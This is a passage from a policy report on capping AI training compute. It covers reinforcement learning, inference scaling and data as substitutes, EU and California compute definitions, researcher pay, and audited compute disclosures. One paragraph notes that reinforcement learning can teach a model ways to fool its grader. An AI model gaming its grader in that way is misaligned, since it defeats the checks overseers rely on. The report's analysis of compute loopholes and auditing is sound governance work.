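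Whether reinforcement learning needs better pretrained models matters even more for a long-lasting limit. A model learns from the attempts that earn a reward. If it solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, the developer needs about 100,000 attempts to get ten successes. If better pretraining raises its success rate to one in 100, 1,000 attempts are enough. Better pretraining can greatly reduce the compute that reinforcement learning needs, which would make the two complements on the hardest tasks. A developer can avoid part of this problem by starting with easier tasks and working up to harder ones.

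OpenAI's results are consistent with reasoning training being partly a substitute for pretraining and partly a complement to it. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI then used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3, which scored 6.5 points higher than o1. These figures suggest diminishing returns when the pretrained model stays about the same, though the models also differ in other improvements. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI evidently still thought better pretraining was worth paying for, but that would make sense whether pretraining and reasoning training were complements or imperfect substitutes.

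Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that does research better than the best humans. That AI could then find ways to build still more capable systems despite the limit. Nobody has tested this, but OpenAI's newest models have a loss under 0.8, much lower than the 0.90 of the model from which it built o3. A limit that froze loss at today's level would therefore leave developers with a better starting point than any they had when reinforcement learning took off. A limit that forced them back to much smaller training runs would be more likely to slow reinforcement learning too.

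Kaplan also worries that progress through reinforcement learning may be more dangerous than progress through pretraining. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning teaches a model whatever earns a high score, including ways to fool the grader. Suppose a limit removes 10 units of capability from pretraining, and developers recover 5 through reinforcement learning. Total capability falls, but total risk falls only if a unit gained through reinforcement learning is less than twice as risky as one from pretraining. Nobody has measured that ratio. A regulator worried about this risk could limit the combined compute of both stages, which most legal definitions of training compute already count together.

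### Inference scaling

A model can use more inference compute by reasoning at greater length before it answers, or by producing many answers from which it picks one. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) give a rough exchange rate between this and training compute:

| Task | Increase in inference compute per request | Training compute it can replace |
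|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

On most tasks the gains usually stop after that. The rates come from work published in 2023, based partly on older models, so they may not hold for systems trained to reason at length. They also vary between tests. On one mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, 1,000 times the inference compute replaced a little more than 100 times the training compute.

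Mathematics and coding are probably exceptions because answers are easier to check. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts, and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. If a program can test the answers, the model can find the correct one. Otherwise it has to guess, and choosing the most common answer fails whenever a particular wrong answer comes up more often than the correct one.

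Each further improvement also takes more compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a pattern that others had observed in experiments, in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. If the first tenfold increase in compute adds five percentage points, the next five require another tenfold increase.

Game-playing programs are an older example of the trade-off between training and inference. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second but had learned very little. By learning which moves were promising, DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the more complex game of Go while examining far fewer positions. Training and search were partial substitutes, but training also made search more useful. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues similarly argue that inference scaling came late to language models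 because early models wrote so poorly that developers gained more from improving them than from generating many weak answers.

The amount of inference compute needed to make up for a smaller training run depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a ceiling forces a developer to cut a training run from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴. In Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP ordinarily needs about 10¹¹ operations at a time for inference. That number grows with the model's size, or roughly with the square root of its training compute, so the larger model would need about 10¹². If these figures are per token, the smaller model needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per token of its answer to catch up, 10 to 100 times as many as the larger one.

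The smaller run saves about 10²⁶ FLOP once, and the extra inference uses up that saving after 1 to 11 trillion tokens. A service that gives a billion 1,000-token answers a day would reach that point in 1 to 11 days. A company whose internal research agents produce 10 billion tokens of answers a day would take between 100 days and three years.

Inference scaling is an expensive substitute for training in a popular chatbot, but a much better one for a small number of valuable tasks inside a developer. AI research is one of these tasks, and much of it involves code that a program can test. A cap on training compute could therefore hold back public products while leaving the developer's internal research relatively unaffected.

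Falling prices will make the extra inference easier to afford. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report an estimated 90% fall in the cost of a unit of inference over 18 months. At that rate, the same money would buy a developer 100 times as much inference per answer after three years. The smaller model would still cost more to run than an equally good large one, because cheaper chips lower the cost of running both.

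### Data

Licensed text costs much less than compute. Press reports in 2024 put Google's agreement with the discussion site Reddit at about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's agreement with the publisher News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. Developers also pay experts to write difficult tasks and grade the answers, and they buy *training environments*, such as a copy of an office program in which a model can practise and be scored automatically. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Anthropic now spends almost ten times that amount on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

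A developer under a cap could easily afford to multiply its spending on data. But if compute is fixed, more ordinary text does almost nothing. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues set out the standard formulas, in which N is the number of a model's internal parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on:

training compute ≈ 6 · N · D

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. With compute fixed, the developer can double the amount of training text (D) only by halving the size of the model (N). The extra text lowers one term of the loss, but the smaller model raises another.

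With constants that DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022, a cap that cuts a developer's training run from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP raises the model's loss by 0.046. Training a smaller model on more text doesn't recover any of this, because the best use of 10²⁵ FLOP is already a model with about 117 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. Doubling the text and halving the model raises the loss by a further 0.004, and quadrupling the text and quartering the model raises it by 0.015.

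The smaller run needs less text, about 14 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion. Bulk text is therefore a complement to training compute, and a compute cap should reduce what developers will pay for more text.

Better text can make up for a smaller training run. If cleaning or rewriting made every token as informative as two ordinary ones, the developer would recover about a third of the lost 0.046, or all of it if every token were as informative as ten. How much developers can improve their text is uncertain, and part of the effort is algorithmic research into which text helps.

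Training a smaller model on more text than the formula's optimum also makes the model cheaper to run. Halving the model's size raises its loss by 0.004 but cuts the cost of running it by about half, so the developer can make about twice as many attempts at each problem for the same money. A developer that relies on inference scaling might therefore accept the slightly higher loss.

Expert-written tasks and environments make reinforcement learning more productive, and the ceiling does not directly affect their supply. They can also extend reinforcement learning to work that a computer cannot easily check, if experts write detailed enough grading instructions. A pretraining limit seems more likely to increase spending on these tasks and environments than on books and newspapers. If the limit also covered reinforcement learning, developers could run fewer attempts and might buy fewer tasks,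 but they would have more reason to choose good ones.

### What legal thresholds already count

A cap on training runs would need a definition of training compute, and laws that impose safety duties above a compute threshold already contain such definitions.

The European definition is broader. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer deciding whether its model poses a systemic risk should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. It also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. The guidelines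 are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the law.

Counting the compute used to generate discarded data can make a large difference. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens generated by another model of the same size. The training takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold of 10²⁵. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, but if the developer keeps only one token in ten, generation adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That brings the total to 2.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

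The guidelines exclude the compute used for exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, evaluations, and training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. In distillation, a developer counts the compute used to generate the larger model's text for the smaller one, but not the compute used to train the larger model.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the model in the example would count as 6 × 10²⁴ or 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, and must consider whether outsiders could verify it.

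Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before either of these texts appeared, and listed four ways to build a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. The later definitions close some of these gaps:

| Technique | Effect on compute | European guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 15% more training can add noticeable general ability | Counted | Counted |
| Reusing a model as a teacher | Saves up to about 90% | Teacher's training not counted | Not mentioned |
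| Expanding a smaller trained model | Saves 20–76% | Earlier training counted | Probably counted as a modification |
| More inference | Can replace about 99% of training on most tasks | Not counted in ordinary use | Not counted in ordinary use |

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for a model that learned from another, or applying the rules to it whenever that other model was above the threshold. For expanded models, they would lower the threshold to reflect the compute saved. They would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This conversion is hard to apply because the rate varies between tasks and a customer may decide how much inference to use.

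For fine-tuning, they recommend counting the additional compute only if it exceeds 15% of the compute used in the original training, to spare the many small developers who adapt existing models. But they derive the 15% from the compute needed to lower pretraining loss by 2%, and Kaplan's figures show that loss is a poor measure of the effects of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1 would have been exempt, since its additional training took only about 5% as much compute as V3's training.

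The European rules have a similar gap when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company making the changes takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Relative to pretraining, a company could therefore do several times as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek did for R1 without taking on those duties.

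Inference remains the largest gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the European threshold, a since-revoked American reporting rule, nor Britain's emerging code of practice covers it. Distillation may matter more under an actual ceiling. A developer could train a model just below the limit, use it to teach a successor of the same size, and repeat the process. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which agents surpassed their teachers with a half to a fifth of the compute needed to train from scratch. If language models could do the same, a developer's models would keep improving while each run complied with the ceiling.

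## Would a compute cap raise the bidding for AI researchers?

A compute cap would raise researchers' pay if companies could use researchers in place of the missing compute, and lower it if researchers need that compute to do useful work. Companies have bid very hard for researchers since 2025 while also buying record amounts of compute, so scarce compute is unlikely to be the reason. Top researchers take years to train, so in the short run higher bids would mostly raise the same people's pay.

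### What Meta offered

The bidding became public in June 2025, while Meta was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses as high as $100 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025).

The $100 million signing bonus is doubtful. *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta* (Gerut, 2025) reports that one of the researchers Meta hired from OpenAI denied it. *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called Altman's account "dishonest". But Siegler quotes Bosworth telling employees that Meta paid a premium for "a small number of leadership roles", and that the $100 million combined several kinds of pay. A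 report cited by HR Dive also put some offers at $100 million in total compensation. So a few people probably did get offers of that size, though not as signing bonuses.

Figures for named individuals come from the press rather than company documents. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* relays a Bloomberg report that Meta agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models, $200 million over several years. Meta also reportedly offered $1.5 billion to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. According to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, that figure assumed top bonuses and a strong share price, and Tulloch refused the offer. He joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount and announced his departure in September 2026.

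The best-documented pay figure is an average across all staff, not only researchers. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) takes its total for the third quarter of 2026 from Anthropic's prospectus. That is $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year.

### Buying teams and changing employers

A company can also hire a start-up's founders and best staff and pay to license its technology, without buying the company. Google did this in 2024 with the chatbot maker Character.AI, reportedly for about $2.7 billion, and so brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. It adds that the US Federal Trade Commission said in a 2025 report that such deals might be unfair competition, and that the Justice Department then investigated Google's. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*,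 宁 (2026) warns that ordinary employees' stock options may end up worthless, since the buyer takes the key people and leaves the company behind.

Individual moves have been frequent too. By 钟's count, about 50 researchers and engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta in a year. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, resigned in July 2026, citing exhaustion. Two days later, she was reported to be leading OpenAI's research on AI that improves itself.

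High pay has not stopped researchers from leaving. 宁 cites data from People in AI showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. In the same data, Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% and had a median tenure of 0.8 years. That short tenure is weak evidence that they leave quickly, because most of a group that grows by 150% in a year arrived during that year.

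### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is about $44 million each, though long-serving staff presumably hold much more than recent recruits.

A stock market listing lets employees turn shares into cash without waiting for a private sale. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that staff, former staff and non-founder directors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Anthropic releases the other restricted shares in stages over about a year. These restrictions delay sales but don't by themselves stop anyone from resigning.

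Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing, but it is too early to answer. Employees who can sell their shares have less financial reason to stay, but a listed company can offer recruits shares with a known price. That price can fall. Shares in the chip company Cerebras dropped sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

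Sudden wealth probably also makes researchers less responsive to pay. Someone with $44 million may care more about colleagues, the purpose of the work or access to chips than about another raise. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly warned staff that more and more recruits are coming for the money rather than the mission (新智元).

### When the number of researchers is fixed

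AI companies can't hire as many top researchers as they like at the same price, the way the architecture firms in the earlier examples could buy drawings. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a recruiter says that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining effort. The number is a guess, but the shortage is plausible because few companies have enough chips for anyone to gain the experience.

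The calculation below is this report's own. It keeps the raffle-like contest between two equal sides for a prize of 100, but the inputs are now research compute and researchers. Without a cap, each side spends 12.5 on compute and employs 12.5 units of researchers at a wage of 1. A regulator then caps compute at 5 per side. The number of researchers cannot change, so the wage adjusts until the two sides together want exactly the researchers who exist. Each side still spends a quarter of the prize times the researchers' share in producing strength, which gives

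wage × 12.5 = 25 · 12.5^ρ / (5^ρ + 12.5^ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers.

| Elasticity | Wage | Spending on researchers per side | Strength | Strength if researchers were unlimited at a wage of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.00 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 15.3 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
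| Perfect substitutes | 1.43 | 17.9 | 8.8 | 12.5 |

At an elasticity of 2, each side spends 2.8 more on researchers, so 38% of the money removed from compute goes to higher pay. This buys no additional research, and each side ends up 33% weaker than before the cap, compared with 22% if it could hire freely. A shortage of researchers therefore makes the cap more effective at slowing development, although the companies' total spending falls by less than their compute spending.

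If compute and researchers are complements, the cap lowers researchers' wages by 43%, because researchers without enough compute add less to a company's chances of winning. Companies would then have less reason to bid for them than before the cap.

Pay could move further than the table shows. In the example, researchers receive half of each side's budget, but Anthropic spent almost six times as much on compute and infrastructure as on employees in the third quarter of 2026. If researchers accounted for 15% of the budget, the same 60% cut in compute would raise the wage to about 1.45 at an elasticity of 2, or lower it to about 0.44 at an elasticity of 0.5, because a modest share of the compute money can change a small payroll a lot. These figures are rough, since Anthropic's compute also serves customers and its payroll includes people who do no research.

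The example also leaves out poaching. A company that hires a rival's researcher also weakens the rival. 宁 argues that companies base their offers on how much they would lose if a competitor hired the researcher. That would raise pay with or without a cap.

The type of cap matters as much as the elasticity. The table describes a limit on all research compute. A ceiling on the size of training runs could free compute for experiments, as it did in the earlier example, where a company's research compute rose from 25 units to 85. If compute and researchers are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, that increase would raise researchers' wage to about 1.55. So a ceiling on training runs could start a bidding war for researchers, even though a limit on research compute would end one under the same conditions.

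### Why pay rose along with compute

Companies were spending more on chips while they bid up researchers' pay. If scarce compute had caused the bidding, they should have been cutting back. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025. Meta expected infrastructure to be the largest cause of its growing expenses that year, and employee pay, driven by technical talent, the second largest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion.

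Two explanations fit this pattern better. One is that compute and researchers may be complements, so that more chips make each researcher more valuable. In the example, if cheaper chips doubled each side's compute and nothing else changed, the wage would rise to 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5 but fall to 0.83 at an elasticity of 2. The other is that the prize may have grown. If it doubled, with no cap and the same researchers, the wage would rise to 2.44 at an elasticity of 0.5 and to 1.56 at an elasticity of 2, and spending on compute would rise in both cases.

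The prize has grown. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, up 1,200% from a year earlier (Kabir). We can't infer the elasticity from the pay boom, because a larger prize would have raised both kinds of spending whatever the elasticity was.

Researchers' choice of employer offers a little more evidence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the people he was recruiting asked for few subordinates and as many chips as possible. He had an interest in saying so, since Meta could offer more chips than most. Moves in China fit this pattern. When start-ups there scaled back their general-purpose models in 2025, many of their technical staff went to ByteDance and Tencent, which were still expanding theirs, according to Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). Some may simply have moved because those companies were hiring. In 2026 more have left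 for companies that build applications, where having the largest cluster of chips matters less.

Recruiters also explain high pay by the amount of compute a researcher controls. 宁 relays their argument that training a frontier model often costs $100 million or more, so a top researcher who improves the training method might save compute worth tens of millions. By that reasoning, a company with fewer chips has less compute to save and should pay researchers less. But a binding cap makes each remaining chip worth more to the company than its market price, so a researcher who specialises in efficient training could earn more even if most others earned less.

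Companies short of compute would provide a better test, and American export controls make Chinese developers the nearest case. Ordinary researchers at these companies now expect at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), twice as much as a year earlier, according to 智能涌现. Estimates of the highest pay range from 20 million yuan, in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), to more than 100 million for a few people at each company, in 智能涌现.

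Rising pay fits the idea that companies were replacing scarce chips with researchers, but Chinese developers were also raising large sums and expanding their compute at the time. Tencent alone made capital investments of 52.8 billion yuan in one quarter. A convincing test would compare companies with similar money and prospects but different access to chips, and no such comparison has been published. The evidence leans towards researchers and compute being complements when a limit covers all research compute. Such a limit would therefore be unlikely to cause a bidding war, though it would not stop one driven by a growing prize.

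### Where more researchers would come from

Higher pay attracts more people over time. If the number of researchers grew by 1% for every 1% rise in the wage, the cap in the example would raise the wage by 12% instead of 22% at an elasticity of 2. Each side would employ 12% more researchers, and its strength would be 8.9, about halfway between the results for a fixed number of researchers and for unlimited hiring at a wage of 1.

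Some of the people hired would leave other useful work. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have together hired more than 80 professors from American universities over the past few years, according to figures from The Atlantic that 钟 cites. Professors who leave stop training students, which reduces the future supply of researchers.

Safety research draws on many of the same people. A university or nonprofit with a fixed salary budget could hire 18% fewer researchers if a cap raised pay by 22%, or 75% more if it lowered pay to 57% of its level without the cap. A limit on research compute could therefore make safety researchers cheaper to hire, provided their own work needs little compute. It is unclear how many people have left safety work for higher pay, because published counts of job moves do not separate safety researchers from others.

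Bidding can also speed up research without increasing the number of researchers, because people take knowledge with them. Developers in China talk about buying a "recipe", meaning the model size, mix of data and training tricks that someone learned through expensive failures. The old employer still has the recipe after the researcher leaves, so both companies now know it. 智能涌现 credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with laying the foundation for ByteDance's video model Seedance. Some candidates reveal their employer's methods as early as the interview.

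If a cap led AI researchers to change jobs more often, weaker developers would catch up faster. That would make the contest closer and give all developers more reason to spend on uncapped inputs. It would also undo some of the cap's effect on capability, and a regulator counting chips or researchers would not detect this.

AI agents could ease the shortage by doing the work of junior researchers, but pay at the top of the Chinese market shows no sign of this yet. Doctoral students who intern on core AI projects at ByteDance, Tencent or Alibaba can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, whereas two years ago the average was about 10,000 yuan a month. Companies may be paying to secure future stars rather than for the interns' work, so pay for less sought-after juniors could be following a different trend.

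If a cap applied only to training runs, companies could spend the diverted money on running more AI agents instead of outbidding each other for researchers, so more of it would pay for research. A cap on all research compute would also limit the agents, which would give companies more reason to keep hiring junior staff.

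## Would a compute cap move competition to where it is harder to observe?

A cap on the size of training runs would probably move competition to where it is harder to observe, because an outsider can see a data centre but not what its chips are doing. The shift would be much easier to see if companies had to account for all their computing, since experiments, reinforcement learning and AI research agents all run on chips. Ideas and any work on undeclared chips would still be hard to observe.

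### Why regulators start with compute

Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating compute on four properties. A regulator can detect compute, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Whoever holds the chips can exclude others from using them. Chips are easy to count, and their speed and memory are easy to measure. Finally, very few companies can supply them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

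Algorithms have almost none of these properties. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.

Sastry and colleagues rate detectability as high for compute, medium for talent, and low for data and algorithms. They do not rate reinforcement learning or inference separately. The table's low ratings for both are based on their warning that finding a data centre does not reveal which models it runs.

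| Input | Visibility to an outsider | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | High | Buildings, power supply, chip sales |
| Hiring | Medium | Job moves and total payroll, but not what people work on |
| Algorithmic research | Low | What the company publishes or former staff reveal |
| Data | Low | Large licensing deals, but not text the company generates itself |
| Reinforcement learning | Low | A better model, once the company releases it |
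| Inference | Low | Some customer traffic, but not internal use |

Hiring is easier to see than research but harder to interpret. A regulator can count researchers, but citation counts and other measures of their quality are poor, as Sastry and colleagues point out. Civil liberties also rightly limit a government's control over who works where.

In the earlier example, a company with 100 units of compute responds to a ceiling by cutting its main training run from 75 units to 15 and moving the other 60 into experiments. It keeps the same building and chips, and its electricity bill stays much the same. A regulator who checked only the largest run would see an 80% cut but miss that research compute had more than tripled.

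### What happens when only one task is measurable

Economists have studied a similar problem in how employers pay their staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing. (In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina found a third option and gave her students the answers.)

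In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. The school can measure only the first, and even that with some error, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each measured unit of t₁. Teachers like their work enough to do some of both without a bonus. The best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · σ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each kind of teaching is worth to the school. C is the teacher's cost of effort, and its subscripts show how the cost of one more unit of a task changes as the teacher does more of that task or the other one. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the displacement rate, or how much of the second task the teacher gives up for each additional unit of the first. The denominator reduces the bonus if the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r), and it equals 1 if either σ² or r is zero.

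Suppose the test is perfectly accurate and each additional hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking. If an hour of basic skills is worth $10 to the school and an hour of thinking $15, the best bonus is 10 − 15 × ½ = $2.50 an hour. A school that ignored the displacement would pay $10. If an hour of thinking were worth more than $20, any bonus would do harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though lateness is easy to check. A builder who earned a bonus for speed would take less care over details that the contract can't specify. Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion, probably because commercial buyers can set and check quality standards.

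A regulator who restricts AI training has the reverse problem, because the regulator wants to discourage both training and hidden research but can measure only training. Changing the signs in the formula gives the best tax on training. If a unit of training does $10 of harm, a unit of hidden research does $15, and half of the training removed by the tax is replaced by hidden research, the best tax is $2.50 per unit. A cap has no tax rate, but the same comparison determines whether tightening it helps. Research that outsiders cannot check may well be more dangerous than a training run that a regulator knows about, which would be a reason for a looser cap or better measurement.

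A tax on training moves effort into hidden research only if the two are substitutes. If hidden research needs large training runs to be useful, they are complements (C₁₂ is negative), so the tax also reduces hidden research and the best tax is more than $10. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive displacement from a worker's limited attention, but a developer can raise more money or hire more people. The size of the effect therefore has to be worked out from the contest rather than from their model.

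They also suggest that an employer can encourage a task it cannot measure by restricting the activities that compete with it. This is why a clerk on a fixed wage usually has less freedom to do private business at work than a salesperson on commission. A regulator could similarly limit a broad set of activities that includes the hidden ones, as a cap on all R&D compute is meant to do.

### When rivals cannot see each other

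Competitors also know less about each other when their inputs are hidden. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's two-stage contest, players spend less in total when they can see each other's long-run efforts before choosing their short-run ones.

The calculation below uses the multiplicative formula to show how visibility can save money. It returns to the earlier example, in which the leader gets nine times as much from each dollar it spends on compute as its follower does, but now both sides build their data centres before deciding how much research to do.

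Once the data centres are standing, each side spends β · v · p₁ · p₂ on research, where β is the exponent of research, v is the prize and p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' chances. This amount falls as the contest becomes more lopsided. A leader who visibly builds a bigger data centre therefore becomes more likely to win and can also spend less on research later. The follower has the opposite incentive, because getting closer to the leader would start an expensive research race. In the first stage, each player spends

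compute spending of player i = α · v · p₁ · p₂ · [1 + β · (pᵢ − pⱼ)]

where α is the exponent of compute and pⱼ is the rival's chance. The last factor is above 1 for the leader and below 1 for the follower. With both exponents at one half and a prize of 100, the results are:

| | Early investment hidden | Early investment visible |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning | 75% | 80% |
| Leader's compute spending | 9.4 | 10.3 |
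| Follower's compute spending | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| Research spending per side | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Total spending | 37.5 | 31.5 |

Hiding the early investment raises total spending by 19%. If the leader's advantage is only 3.5 to 1, Parrack's ratio for one American lab and one Chinese lab, the increase is 7%. Hiding the investment makes no difference between equal firms, so the earlier results for them still hold.

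Other models also predict that visible leads discourage effort. In *To Fight or to Give Up?*, two players watch each other's positions until a deadline. They try hard while they are tied, but effort collapses soon after one of them takes the lead. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) studies a two-stage contest in which the highest total bid wins, and finds that second-stage bids are generally lower when one player has a larger head start.

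A compute cap might raise spending by moving competition from data centres, which rivals can see, into early research, which they can't. This is an inference that nobody has tested for AI, and the effect would probably be small, because it depends on the sides being unequal and a tight common cap on compute makes them more equal. With more competitors, secrecy might even lower spending. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) studies players who move one after another and finds that seeing earlier players' efforts raises total effort when there are at least three players. Several companies compete at the frontier of AI, though they do not take turns. The risk that a regulator will be unable to observe research is therefore a stronger objection to a cap than the risk that secrecy will make rivals spend more.

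### Making companies account for their compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed *verified compute allocation disclosures*, in which companies regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development needs these disclosures, even rules that do not mention compute. For example, to enforce a rule that a company must wait before using a new model internally, an auditor would have to know that none of the company's chips was running that model.

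Larsen and Dean describe how the system would work. The company would keep a database of every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. It would also record further details for each kind of work:

| Kind of work | Further details |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets; which AI agent started the job, and which jobs and agents it started in turn |
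| Serving customers | Model, amount of text, whether the output feeds into training, and a transcript unless the customer has a no-retention agreement |
| Internal use of models | The same details, plus any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Model, amount of text, and which jobs it was monitoring |

The company would next convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would also estimate how much compute was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or newly installed.

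Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its methods, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, from those it had classed as something other than capability research. If 10% of the compute in that class was really used for capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If 2% was, the chance would be 45% for one report but nearly 100% over a year of reports. These figures assume the descriptions are honest and readers can tell what a project is for.

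Larsen and Dean want misreporting to carry penalties. They would start by including the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move them into financial reports or a law with stronger penalties. They expect executives who risk punishment to check their own staff more carefully. The Formula One cost cap similarly requires senior executives to certify their team's accounts.

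Lifland explains that an auditor would have to confirm that the company has correctly described the compute it discloses and that it has no other compute. A company could therefore try to evade the cap by misclassifying work or hiding compute. Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of their system would withstand a company determined to mislead auditors, but they argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

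How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability research might really be using 26%, nearly a third more. If it is 6% of the research figure, the true share would be only about 21%. Either way, the estimate is a forecast for a system that its designers proposed in November and published quickly, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

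Auditors may also be hard to find. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff the independent organisations that some lawmakers want, and that training more could take longer than many realise. A proposal in Massachusetts would give such organisations early access to models and the power to question companies. Most people who could tell a capability experiment from a safety experiment are researchers whom AI companies are already trying to hire.

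Auditors working inside a company with its government's support could inspect its code and interview its staff. Checking a foreign rival is harder, because neither side wants to reveal its models or methods. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this problem at a workshop in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). One method they discussed was recomputation, in which an inspector repeats part of a declared job to see whether the results match. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to use, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

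### How much would stay hidden?

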